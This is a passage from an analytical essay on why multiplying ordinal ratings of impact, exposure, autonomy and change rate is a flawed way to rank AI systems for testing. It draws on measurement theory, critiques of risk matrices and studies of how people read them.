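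Many rating scales count the zeros in a quantity, so each extra point means a tenfold increase. If one system fails 1,000 times a year at £1,000 per failure, and another fails 10 times a year at £100,000 per failure, both lose £1 million a year. The first system is rated 3 for frequency and 3 for cost, and the second is rated 1 and 5. Adding the ratings gives 6 for both, which correctly shows that they are equal. Multiplying gives 9 and 5, which wrongly makes the first system look worse. Annual loss is frequency multiplied by cost, but the ratings are logarithms of those quantities, and multiplying logarithms doesn't give a useful number.

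ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, handles this properly. Engineers rate a hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, which Krisper describes as logarithmic scales, and add the ranks. Failure mode and effects analysis multiplies its ratings instead. In the car-industry criteria that Maisano and colleagues reproduce, an occurrence rating of 10 means a failure probability of about 10%, 7 means about 1%, 5 about 0.05% and 4 about 0.01%. Going from 5 to 10 makes a failure about 200 times as likely but only doubles the risk priority number.

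Adding unweighted ratings works only if a step up multiplies the risk by the same factor on every scale. Suppose each impact level stands for ten times the harm of the one below, while each level of the other factors only doubles the risk. Then the company should weight the impact rating about 3.3 times as heavily as the others, because log 10 ÷ log 2 is 3.3. The payments agent would come first, with 50 times the risk of the document assistant. The company can set these weights only if it knows roughly how much harm or risk each level stands for, which labels from "low" to "very high" don't specify.

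### The trouble with zero

Equal steps would not make the product meaningful either. Suppose the company established that the steps on each of its four scales were equal, making them interval scales. It could still add a constant to the codes without losing information. If it numbered the levels 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5, the chatbot's codes would be 3, 6, 3 and 5, and its score would be 270. The payments agent would also score 270, and the document assistant would drop to last with 4⁴ = 256. Adding 1 to every code raises every system's total by 4, so ranking by sums would give the same order as before. Products depend on where zero is, which ordinal and interval scales do not fix.

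Scales that start at 0 cause a more obvious problem. Suppose the payments agent's developers freeze it, and its change rate falls to the lowest level. With codes from 0 to 4, its score is 4 × 1 × 3 × 0 = 0, the same as that of a spelling checker at the lowest level on every factor. But the agent still moves money largely on its own and could have had a serious flaw since its release.

A zero should cancel the other factors when it stands for a real absence, because an event that never happens causes no loss. But the lowest level on a form usually means "little" or "rarely", not "none". Starting the scale at 1 prevents a score of 0, but a rating of 1 still keeps the product low, and how low depends on the arbitrary choice to start at 1. OWASP's formula gives absent agent factors a 0, but it adds the factors, so a 0 doesn't cancel the others.

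### What survives every recoding

Some comparisons come out the same under any positive codes that increase with the ratings. If the portfolio had a fourth system, an internal drafting tool rated 1, 3, 2 and 3 in the usual order, the document assistant would dominate it, because the assistant is rated at least as high on every factor and higher on two. The assistant would therefore have the higher product under any such codes. The chatbot would also dominate the drafting tool.

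Comparisons are less safe when neither system dominates the other. Each system is then rated higher on some factor, and the company can put either one first by making that factor's codes increase enough between the two systems' ratings. For example, the payments agent outscores the drafting tool by 80 to 18, but the drafting tool has a higher exposure rating, 3 against 2. If the exposure codes are 1, 2, 50, 51 and 52, the payments agent still scores 80, but the drafting tool scores 300.

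How many comparisons does dominance settle? Suppose the ratings of two systems are independent and all five levels are equally likely. On one factor, the chance that the first system is rated at least as high as the second is 15 in 25, or 0.6. On all four factors it is 0.6⁴ = 0.1296. This includes the case where the two systems have identical ratings, which has a chance of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 and which isn't dominance. Either system could be the dominant one, so the probability is

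**2 × (0.6⁴ − 0.2⁴) = 0.256**

Dominance therefore determines the order of about 26% of pairs, and the order of nearly all the rest depends on the codes. A portfolio of 30 such systems has 435 pairs, and the ratings alone would determine the order of about 111 of them. The share falls with each factor the company adds, from 64% with two factors to 42% with three.

Real ratings are probably not independent. If the systems with the most autonomy also tend to have the most impact and the most users, dominance will rank more pairs. It will rank fewer if the widely used systems are mostly harmless and the dangerous ones have few users, as with the chatbot and the payments agent. Dominance doesn't rank any of the pairs among A, B and C.

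A company can get a complete ranking that survives recoding if it puts its factors in strict order of importance. For failure analysis, Wheeler suggests writing the three ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, and sorting the codes. Recoding can't affect the ranking because it depends only on which ratings are higher. With impact first, the company would test the payments agent, then the document assistant, then the chatbot. The drawback is that no amount of exposure can make up for one level of impact. One reader of Wheeler's article asked which was the higher risk, 799 or 811. The method ranks 811 higher even though its other two ratings are 1s and those of 799 are 9s, so I can see why the reader was uneasy.

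### How the product could earn its meaning

So the ratings alone can't justify multiplying them, but judgements about whole systems might. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory called conjoint measurement. David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed it at length in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Tversky (1967) describes the problem as finding scales for the factors from only the order of their joint effects.

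Luce and Suppes use mass as an example. An object's mass depends on its volume and on what it is made of. A pan balance shows only which of two objects is heavier. But if the comparisons satisfy certain conditions, we can use them to work out a number for each volume and a number for each material, without first measuring density, so that the products rank all the objects by mass.

The company would use experts instead of a balance. The experts would compare pairs of imaginary systems and say which is riskier, and the company would check whether their answers have the structure that a product requires. The theory has two main conditions for that structure.

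The first is *independence*. If one level of a factor is worse than another, it must be worse whatever the levels of the other factors. Suppose the experts think that frequent updates make an internal tool riskier, because each update can introduce a fault, but make a public chatbot safer, because each update breaks some of the tricks that strangers share for getting past its safeguards. Then a high change rate is worse at low exposure and better at high exposure. No choice of positive codes can reproduce this pattern, whether the company multiplies them or adds them.

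The second condition, *double cancellation*, is about the sizes of the steps. Take systems that differ only in impact and exposure, and suppose the experts make two judgements:

- Impact 4 with exposure 3 is at least as risky as impact 3 with exposure 4.
- Impact 3 with exposure 2 is at least as risky as impact 2 with exposure 3.

The first judgement implies that going from 3 to 4 matters at least as much for impact as for exposure. The second implies the same for going from 2 to 3. Together they commit the experts to a third judgement, that impact 4 with exposure 2 is at least as risky as impact 2 with exposure 4. To see this in symbols, write *f* for the impact codes and *g* for the exposure codes in a sum:

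- f(4) + g(3) ≥ f(3) + g(4)
- f(3) + g(2) ≥ f(2) + g(3)

Adding the two lines and cancelling f(3) and g(3), which appear on both sides, leaves f(4) + g(2) ≥ f(2) + g(4). If the experts accept the first two judgements and reject the third, no codes will fit their answers, even though they may satisfy independence perfectly. (Luce and Suppes use a version with ties in place of "at least as risky", which they call the Thomsen condition.)

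Luce and Suppes explain that with three or more factors, a stronger form of independence makes the second condition unnecessary. The experts' trade-offs between some of the factors must stay the same whatever the levels of the rest. This requirement is hard to meet for AI systems. When a person approves every action, experts might worry more about a widely used system with modest impact than about a little-used one with severe impact, because the approver would probably stop the severe failure. When nobody approves actions, they might reasonably worry more about the little-used system, and a product of the factors could not represent both judgments.

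A company could test these conditions with a questionnaire. It would describe two systems that differ in impact and exposure but share the same autonomy and change rate, and ask each expert which to worry about more. Later, it would repeat the pair with a different shared autonomy and change rate. If an expert's choice changes, that counts against independence. For double cancellation, it would ask sets of three questions like the ones above. The descriptions should be in words, because an expert who sees a 4 and a 3 may just multiply them. Some questions should appear twice with identical wording, to show how often the experts contradict themselves by accident. The company would have to test a sample of the possible combinations, since there are 100 ways to choose three levels from each of just two five-level factors.

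The company could then look for the codes directly. Four factors with five levels each have 20 codes, and each answer becomes an inequality between sums of codes. A standard linear programme either finds numbers that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist. This search is also the more reliable test on short scales, because the theorem assumes finely graded factors. With only five levels, a set of answers can satisfy both conditions even when no codes fit. The Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP, Narayanan and Nagaraj, and Aldridge and Krawciw report no such test of their formulas.

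The theory also settles the argument between multiplying and adding, because the two are the same model with different codes. If some set of codes reproduces the experts' order when added, then raising *e* to the power of each code gives another set that reproduces it when multiplied. Multiplying and adding gave the company different rankings only because it used the codes 1 to 5 for both. The company has to get the codes right, and the experts' answers are evidence about what they should be.

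Passing the test would justify a ranking but not a division of the budget, because the company could still multiply any factor's codes by a constant or raise all the codes to a common power, as described earlier. Suppose two systems score 80 and 40. Dividing 30 tester-days in proportion to the scores gives them 20 and 10 days. If the company squares all its codes, the scores become 6,400 and 1,600, and the same rule gives 24 and 6 days. Both sets of codes fit the experts' answers equally well. To choose between them, the company would have to tie the score to something with a real unit, such as pounds lost per year.

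The experts could also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Conjoint measurement tests whether their judgements have the form of a product, not whether the systems they worry about are the ones that fail.

### Are Stevens's rules too strict?

Many statisticians never accepted the idea that the type of scale limits what one may calculate. Stevens himself wavered, admitting that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, that this often led to "fruitful results", and that outlawing the practice would probably do no good.

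*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) is the most famous attack on the rule that numbers used as labels can't be averaged. In this humorous story, a professor sells shirt numbers to a university's football players, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels and can't be averaged, but a statistician averages them anyway and tests whether such low numbers could have come up by chance. When the professor objects again, the statistician replies that the numbers don't know where they came from.

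Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that a number's scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, so a rule that fixes the type in advance will forbid useful calculations. In their example, the hosts of a reception gave guests numbered raffle tickets at the door, and ticket 126 won. A guest checked her ticket against the winning number, using it as a label. She then looked round and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Both uses were valid, but the second relied on knowing that the hosts had given out the tickets in order.

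They also borrow an example from Tukey. A badly calibrated postal balance ranks parcels correctly by weight but gets the ratios between them wrong, so its readings are only ordinal under Stevens's rules. A sensible person would correct the readings and keep treating weight as a quantity with meaningful ratios.

I think these objections are right about data analysis but support the product score only a little. Lord's statistician was asked whether a set of shirt numbers was unusually low, which is a fair question about the numbers themselves. The company cares about the numbers on its form only as a guide to harm. The raffle tickets worked as a count because of an extra fact about how the hosts gave them out, and the company has no such fact about its levels.

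Another defence is that uneven steps rarely make much difference in practice. Velleman and Wilkinson cite work from the 1960s and 1980s that used simulations and the central limit theorem to support this for typical data, though they find the arguments somewhat ad hoc. The theorem concerns averages over many observations, whereas a product score multiplies four ratings for one system without averaging. In the portfolio, ordinary changes to the codes can reverse the order of the systems.

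Velleman and Wilkinson still give scale types a role. They recommend doing the analysis first and then asking whether the data could plausibly have the scale that the conclusion needs. This is a good rule for product scores, and it is less strict than Stevens's test because it doesn't require a comparison to hold under absurd codes.

The payments agent doesn't dominate the drafting tool, so the ratings alone don't settle which is riskier. But for the drafting tool to be riskier, raising exposure and change rate from level 2 to level 3 would have to add more risk than raising impact from the bottom level to the top and autonomy from 2 to 4. Hardly anyone would believe that, and the agent scores higher under all four sets of codes in the table, so the company can reasonably test it first. Tukey's balance also suggests correcting the codes wherever staff know roughly what the levels stand for,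 which would settle more pairs.

The document assistant's lead over the payments agent does not pass the test. The assistant is one level higher on exposure and on change rate, 3 against 2 on both, which multiplies its score by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 when the levels are coded 1 to 5. The agent is higher on impact, 5 against 3, and on autonomy, 4 against 3, which multiplies its score by 5/3 × 4/3 = 2.22. To rank the assistant first, the company has to believe that the differences in exposure and change rate matter about 1% more than the differences in impact and autonomy, but nobody who filled in the form was judging that finely.

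## How often does a product score misrank?

A misranking places a system with lower actual risk above one with higher actual risk. Counting misrankings requires knowing the actual risks or assuming something about them, so no single rate applies to all portfolios. Most of the research concerns risk matrices, which are grids with frequency (or probability) along one side, severity along the other and a priority in each cell. Multiplying two ratings is one way to fill in such a grid, so most of the findings also apply to product scores.

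### A small leak ranked above a large one

In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. The scale for volume runs from 1 (up to 0.1 litres) to 4 (more than 10 litres), and the scale for frequency runs from 1 (yearly) to 4 (daily). The car gets 2 for volume and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane gets 4 and 1, which multiply to 4, so the car ranks first even though the plane leaks more oil overall.

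The plane leaks 200 litres a year. The car leaks half a litre a week, or 26 litres a year, though Krisper puts its total at about 100. The plane therefore leaks nearly eight times as much as the car, rather than twice as much, so the misranking is worse than the paper suggests.

Adding the ratings would not fix this, because both sums are 5. Much of the error arises when the ratings are assigned, before any arithmetic, through range compression, where very different quantities get the same rating. A leak of 100 litres is rated the same as a leak of 11 litres, and an event that happens twice a year is rated the same as one that happens once a year.

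Categories with no upper limit are especially prone to misranking. Krisper retells a case in which a US military safety standard gives its top frequency rating both to spilling one ounce of fuel five times an hour and to spilling ten pounds once a week. The ten-pound spill gets a higher severity rating, so it ranks first. But the small spills add up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds. A company that gives its top exposure rating to every system open to the public would have the same problem, since one chatbot might have a thousand users and another ten million.

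### What a consistent matrix must look like

The fuel example comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known critique of these grids. Cox asked what rules a matrix would have to follow for its colours to agree with actual risk, taken as frequency times severity. The colours are green for the lowest priority, red for the highest and yellow for anything between. There are three conditions:

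- *Weak consistency*: every hazard in a red cell has a higher actual risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a small rise in frequency and severity cannot take a hazard straight from green to red.
- *Consistent colouring*: hazards with equal risk get the same colour, as far as possible.

The last condition needs the qualification because curves of equal risk slope downwards across the grid while cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so some cells must contain a mixture of risks. Cox enforces the condition for red and green cells and allows the mixtures in yellow cells.

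These conditions leave very little choice, though they seem modest. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the proofs. One example is a three-by-three matrix whose frequency and severity axes each run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds.

Weak consistency rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Suppose the middle cell were green and the cell to its right, with higher severity, were red. A hazard with severity 0.65 and frequency 0.65 would be green, with a risk of 0.42, while one with severity 0.70 and frequency 0.35 would be red, with a risk of 0.25. The same misranking can happen across any shared edge, because the curve of equal risk through the middle of the edge passes into both cells.

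Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row, where frequency is lowest, and in the left column, where severity is lowest. If the bottom-right cell were red, it would contain a hazard with a severity of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.01, for a risk of 0.009. The bottom-left cell, which has to be green, contains a hazard with a severity and frequency of 0.3, for a risk of 0.09, ten times as high.

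With the other two conditions, the bottom row and left column must be all green. The next row and column can't contain red, because a red cell there would touch a green one. A three-by-three matrix with three colours therefore has only one permitted colouring, with one red cell at the top right, three yellow cells and five green. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, and Krisper reports that a five-by-five matrix has two.

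A matrix can meet all of Cox's conditions and still misrank hazards, because the conditions only guarantee that red hazards have higher risk than green ones. For example, in the five-by-five colouring that Krisper prints, a hazard with a 39% chance of nearly the worst possible harm is green. A hazard with a 41% chance of harm 61% as bad is yellow, although its risk is about a third lower.

The colouring also depends on scales that start at zero and rise in equal steps. If each level were ten times the one below, and the lowest level started above zero, a rare catastrophe could be a far greater risk than anything in the bottom-left cell, so it would not have to be green. Red cells still could not touch green ones, because curves of equal risk slope downwards on those scales too.

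Matrices in use often break even the basic rules. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers in one review of them assigned colours inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

### How many pairs a matrix can separate

Cox found that typical matrices can compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and without ambiguity, and gives "less than 10%" as an example. It is easy to see why the figure is so low. Even in a matrix that meets all three conditions, the colours settle the order of two hazards only when one is red and the other is green. If frequency and severity are independent and every value is equally likely, the chance of this in the three-by-three matrix is

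**2 × 5/9 × 1/9 = 12%**

The same calculation gives 22% for the four-by-four matrix and 16% for Krisper's five-by-five one, so adding levels doesn't always help. Some of the other pairs are still ranked correctly, because yellow hazards are riskier than green ones on average, and a user who tests yellow first will usually be right. But the user can't tell from the colours which of these comparisons are wrong, and the colours don't rank two hazards of the same colour.

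*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, shows that multiplying ratings can give the same score to risks that differ by a factor of almost a thousand. This violates the paper's requirement that scenarios with the same score represent similar risks.

Adding factors widens the range of risks that can share the same ratings. If each level of a scale covers a tenfold range, two hazards with identical ratings for frequency and severity can differ in risk by almost a hundredfold. With four such factors, and risk proportional to all of them, the difference can be almost ten thousandfold, so the document assistant's four 3s could describe anything from a minor nuisance to the company's most urgent problem.

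### When frequency and severity pull in opposite directions

Cox shows that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a manager would do better to choose at random.

Suppose a company calls a loss high if it is at least £500,000 and a probability high if it is at least 50% a year. A hazard has high priority if both are high, medium priority if only one is, and low priority if neither is. Scoring each low as 1 and each high as 2, then multiplying the two scores, gives the same order. Now suppose that each hazard's loss in millions of pounds and its probability add up to 0.75. Here are three such hazards with their expected losses (probability times loss).

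| Loss | Yearly probability | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 65% | Medium | £65,000 |
| £350,000 | 40% | Low | £140,000 |
| £650,000 | 10% | Medium | £65,000 |

The low-priority hazard has more than twice the expected loss of either medium-priority one. Every low-priority hazard on this line has an expected loss of at least £125,000, and every medium-priority hazard has less than that, so the matrix misranks every pair with different priorities.

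If the losses are spread evenly between zero and £750,000, a third of the hazards are low priority and two-thirds are medium. The chance that two random hazards have different priorities is 4/9, and the matrix puts all of those pairs in the wrong order. If the manager tosses a coin for the rest, 28% of all pairs end up in the right order, compared with 50% if the manager tosses a coin for every pair.

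The result depends on strong assumptions. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's version, which also has two levels per factor and puts every hazard on a straight line. The line's position matters as much as its slope. If the loss and the probability added up to 1.2 instead of 0.75, the trade-off would be just as strict, but every high-priority hazard would have an expected loss of at least £350,000 and every medium one would have less. The same matrix would then correctly rank every pair of hazards with different priorities. A negative correlation therefore suggests that the ratings may be misleading, but it doesn't show that they are.

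Still, the warning applies to many portfolios. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because risk management has already made the severe hazards rarer. The company's chatbot and payments agent fit this pattern.

### 55 scores for 625 combinations

Engineers found different problems with the risk priority number. Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), lists gaps in the scale, identical scores for failures with very different characteristics, and uneven sensitivity to small changes.

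Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products, so 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur as scores. The six highest possible scores are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. Many combinations also share a score. For example, 24 combinations tie at 120, including a severity of 10 with an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 4, and a severity of 2 with an occurrence of 10 and a detection of 6.

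Four scales from 1 to 5 have the same problems. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations but only 55 different products. A product depends on how many of the ratings are 5s, how many are 3s, and how many twos the remaining ratings contribute as factors (none for a 1, one for a 2 and two for a 4). If *k* of the four ratings are 3s or 5s, there are *k* + 1 ways to divide them between the two numbers, and the other 4 − *k* ratings can contribute anywhere from 0 to 2(4 − *k*) twos. Taking *k* from 0 to 4 gives

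**1 × 9 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 55**

The highest scores are 625, 500, 400, 375 and 320, with no possible scores between them. Lower scores are closer together, and more combinations share each one. The most combinations, 36, share a score of 60. If all combinations are equally likely, two random systems tie about 2.8% of the time, or about 12 tied pairs in a portfolio of 30 systems.

Suppose the company decides to test everything that scores above 300. Only the five highest scores qualify, and only 19 of the 625 combinations produce them. Any threshold from 300 to 319 would give the same result. Another 12 combinations score exactly 300, so a rule of "300 or above" would include 31 combinations instead of 19, a difference that someone drafting the rule might not notice.

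The rule also excludes any system with a rating below 3. An agent with the top rating of 5 for impact, exposure and autonomy but a 2 for change rate scores 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 250, so nobody tests it. A system with one 5 and three 4s scores 320 and gets a test. Staff could get the agent tested by rating its change rate 3 instead of 2, which would raise its score to 375.

The score is unevenly sensitive to its ratings. One level of change rate changes that agent's score by 125 points, but changes the score of a system with the lowest rating on everything else by only one point. Ordinary disagreement between assessors can therefore change a score substantially. If an assessor rates the document assistant one level higher or lower on a single factor, its score goes from 81 to 108 or 54. Either change is much larger than its one-point lead.

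### How much of the error comes from multiplying?

It is possible to separate the effect of the arithmetic from the effect of bad ratings. Suppose staff rate every system correctly, and all steps are equal in the sense that makes the order of the sums correct. If all 625 combinations are equally likely, comparing every possible pair gives these results:

- The product reverses the order of 2.7% of pairs.
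- It ties another 0.7% of pairs that have different risks.
- It puts 7.8% of pairs in an order although their risks are equal.

Multiplying the ratings would reverse surprisingly few pairs, about 12 of the 435 in a portfolio of 30 systems, but some of the reversals are serious. A system with ratings of 1, 5, 5 and 5 scores 125, while one with 3, 3, 4 and 4 scores 144. The first system's ratings add up to 16 and the second's to 14, so if each one-point increase in a rating doubles the risk, the first system has four times the risk of the second but a lower score.

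The result is much worse if the steps are unequal. When a step in impact multiplies the risk by ten and the other steps double it, the product misranks roughly one pair in six (an estimate that treats the logarithms of the scores as normally distributed). Random choice would misrank half the pairs, so the score is still useful, but this estimate assumes that every rating is correct.

Real ratings also bunch together, which makes the scores less informative. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, cites a finding by the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard that 75% of the scores in a set of IT projects were either 3 or 4. If every rating in the company's portfolio were a 3 or a 4, its 30 systems would have to share five possible products (81, 108, 144, 192 and 256).

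### Tests with real infections and real readers

These calculations rely on invented distributions of risk, but Vatanpour and colleagues used real hazards, namely infections that people can catch from donated blood. They had considered drinking water, where matrices are common, but found that little of the monitoring data could be used to estimate health risks.

They took 12 infections, with frequencies mostly from blood donors in Canada between 1987 and 1996, and assigned each a severity from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's result requires. They then placed the infections in a matrix based on UK National Health Service criteria, in which each frequency level covers a tenfold range.

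The matrix placed infections in only two categories and misranked none between them. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, had a calculated risk of 90 and was rated medium, while TT virus had a risk of 3 and was rated low. However, range compression was severe, with risks in the low category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

Vatanpour and colleagues got a reversal only by generating four more hazards from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these were in the medium category with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, well below the risk of TT virus, which was in the low category. This shows that a reversal is possible with realistic numbers, but not that reversals are common. The sample was also small, with only twelve infections and none in the two highest categories, and the researchers judged the severities themselves. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices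 to inform decisions but should not rely on them alone to make decisions.

People can misread a correct matrix. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. They modelled their matrix on the one in the UK National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country. Its likelihood levels are labelled 1 to 5, although each level is five times as likely as the one below.

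In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw information about flood risks in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph of text, then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. People averaged 7.60 correct answers with the standard matrix and 7.21 with the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only format with a statistically significant advantage over the text was a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, with an average of 7.75.

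The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was told that each level was five times the one before. Sutherland and colleagues found that the average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the larger ones. The improvement remained when they left out questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels. So numbering the levels 1 to 5 seems to make it harder to see how far apart they are, even for readers who have just read an explanation.

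The participants were members of the public, few of whom had used a matrix before. The experiment tested how well they understood the ratings, not whether the ratings were right. Professional risk managers might do better, but even with the larger labels, participants got only 58% of the comparisons right. A company should therefore not assume that managers will notice a misleading score just because the individual ratings are next to it.

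### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices mainly because they keep a workshop on track and get people talking about risks, which Talbot thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. This defense seems right but limited. When one person rates the payments agent's exposure 2 and another rates it 4, they may discover that the second person knows about a supplier whose invoices the agent reads. The company benefits from that conversation whether or not it multiplies the ratings.

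In the 2023 article, which ends by promoting risk-assessment software, Talbot replies to Cox point by point. To address poor resolution, Talbot advises combining risks until there are no more than 20 or 30, which should fit comfortably on a five-by-five grid. That may work when many risks overlap, but a company with 300 AI systems can't merge them into 30. Combining risks also lets people influence the result. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns about the reverse, "accident splitting", in which someone divides one safety issue into several accidents that each appear less risky. A team could do the same by registering one large agent as five small ones.

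Talbot also argues that ratings cluster in the middle because real risks do. Organisations have already dealt with the frequent, severe risks, and nobody bothers to record the rare, mild ones. This is probably partly true, but if those two groups are missing, the remaining risks will tend to be either frequent and mild or rare and severe, the pattern in which Cox found the worst errors. Talbot replies that such risks are difficult for every method, and that people should evaluate each one separately before deciding what to do.

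Talbot agrees with the critics about multiplication, writing that using matrices to multiply likelihood by consequence "sets them up to fail", and calls this an easy problem to fix. The article therefore defends the grid and the discussion around it, but not the product score. Talbot also points out that many successful organisations use matrices, but they might have done just as well without them.

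A stronger defence is to build a better matrix and check its results. Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, do this for weather warnings in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. Their example is a service that warns Sydney about heavy rain, with severity levels of more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day. The forecaster estimates the probability of exceeding each amount and finds the matching cell in each column. The service then issues the highest warning level among those cells.

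The levels overlap on purpose, so a day with 210 millimetres of rain counts towards all three. If they didn't overlap, a forecaster might give a 9% chance to each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. If the lowest warning needed a 10% chance in some category, this forecast would trigger no warning, despite a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would trigger one. With overlapping levels, the more threatening forecast can't get the lower warning.

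Taggart and Wilke also require that the warning level never falls as probability or severity rises, and that the whole bottom row and left column mean no warning. The second rule matches part of Cox's theorem, but their reason is practical, since the bottom row includes a probability of zero and any warning there would be permanent.

The matrix also comes with a way to score forecasters. Suppose the service wants a warning whenever the chance of extreme rain is at least 20%. A false alarm adds 0.2 points to the forecaster's penalty and a miss adds 0.8. If the forecaster believes the chance is *q*, the expected penalty is 0.2 × (1 − *q*) for choosing a category above the threshold and 0.8 × *q* for choosing one below it. The first is smaller exactly when *q* is more than 0.2, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The service can add up the penalties over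 many days to find out who forecasts well. In a simulation of six forecasters, the scores correctly ranked those who differed only in their information or only in how closely they followed the rules.

The company could borrow much of this. It could replace "impact 4" with the chance that a system will cause a loss of more than £100,000 in the next year, and ask for similar estimates at £10,000 and £1 million. These estimates would have a fixed meaning, and the company could later check them against what happened. But weather forecasts for Sydney can be checked every day, while Krisper notes that years can pass between a risk assessment and the event it was about. With three AI systems and few serious failures, the company would have to wait a long time to tell a good assessor from a lucky one.

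## Do impact, exposure, autonomy and change rate belong in one product?

Suppose the company knows how many times a year people use each system, what a failure costs in pounds, what share of the system's actions nobody checks, and how many times a month the system changes. All four factors are then on ratio scales, so the company can legitimately multiply them. But the product will be useful only if the factors also combine by multiplication to determine how much harm a system does.

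### Exposure times impact

For a system that can fail in one way, the yearly loss is

**expected loss = attempts × chance of failure × chance the failure takes effect × loss per failure**

An attempt is any occasion when the system could go wrong, such as a customer's question or an attacker's prompt. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions a year and 1 in 1,000 gets a harmful answer. If half the people who get a harmful answer act on it and lose £40 each, the expected loss is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × £40 = £2,000 a year. Doubling either the number of attempts or the loss per person would double the expected loss, which is a good reason to multiply exposure by impact.

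The reasoning is weaker for harm that can happen only once. After one attacker has published the company's customer database, a second attacker who gets in adds little harm, so the risk depends on the chance of at least one success. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of a breach, 1,000 give 63% and 10,000 make it almost certain. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts multiplies exposure by ten but risk by only about 1.6.

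The company's four factors don't include a separate rating for the chance of failure, so a well-defended payments agent and a badly defended one get the same score. The company can't know this chance exactly, since estimating it is a large part of why anyone tests, but it usually has some evidence, such as the results of the last test.

### Autonomy acts twice

Autonomy affects two terms of the formula. Suppose the payments agent makes 20 mistaken payments a year of £2,000 each, and a clerk who approves every payment catches nine in ten of the mistakes. The company loses 20 × 0.1 × £2,000 = £4,000 a year. If it removes the clerk, all 20 mistakes take effect, and the agent makes each mistaken payment five times before anyone checks the monthly accounts. The loss rises to 20 × £10,000 = £200,000, which is 50 times as much, because failures are ten times as likely to take effect and each costs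 five times as much.

A company might therefore have good reason to give autonomy extra weight. But rating forms can do this by accident, because staff rate impact by picturing the system as it runs today. On Narayanan and Nagaraj's scales, for example, the top impact rating of 10 describes an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. The lack of human confirmation also gives the agent the top autonomy rating, so the same fact raises both ratings.

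If the firm adds a person who approves every action, autonomy falls from 5 to 1. Impact should fall too, perhaps from 10 to 5, the scale's benchmark for an agent that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. The product of the two then falls tenfold, from 50 to 5, whereas the change in autonomy alone would cut it fivefold.

Krisper points out that two factors that always agree give no more information than one. Impact and autonomy come close to that in Narayanan and Nagaraj's invented inventory, with a correlation of 0.92, so multiplying them is much like squaring one of them. This hardly alters the ranking, but it widens the gaps between scores, which matters if the company uses cut-offs or divides a budget in proportion to the scores.

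One remedy is to define impact as the harm from a single action that takes effect, and autonomy as the likelihood that nobody stops the action or its repeats. The company can check the autonomy rating against its records. If the clerk approved 5,000 payments last year and refused none, the company may have rated the agent's autonomy too low.

Krisper makes a related complaint about detection ratings in failure mode analysis, asking whether a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. Its severity stays the same, but the expected loss falls if somebody detects the failure in time and stops it.

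### Change rate and stale test results

Impact, exposure and autonomy describe what happens when a system fails, whereas change rate mostly describes how much the company can still rely on its last test.

Call a change relevant if it could alter a test's result, and suppose relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a month. Divide the *t* months since the last test into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, so the chance of none in all *n* intervals is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rt*). The chance of at least one relevant change since the test is therefore

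**1 − exp(−rt)**

With one change every two months (*r* = 0.5), the chance is 39% after one month, 78% after three and 95% after six. Doubling the rate has the same effect as doubling the time, because the formula uses only their product. The figures below for the company's portfolio are invented.

| System | Change rating | Relevant changes a month | Months since last test | Chance of at least one change |
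|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chatbot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| B, payments agent | 2 | 0.25 | 12 | 95% |
| C, document assistant | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 39% |

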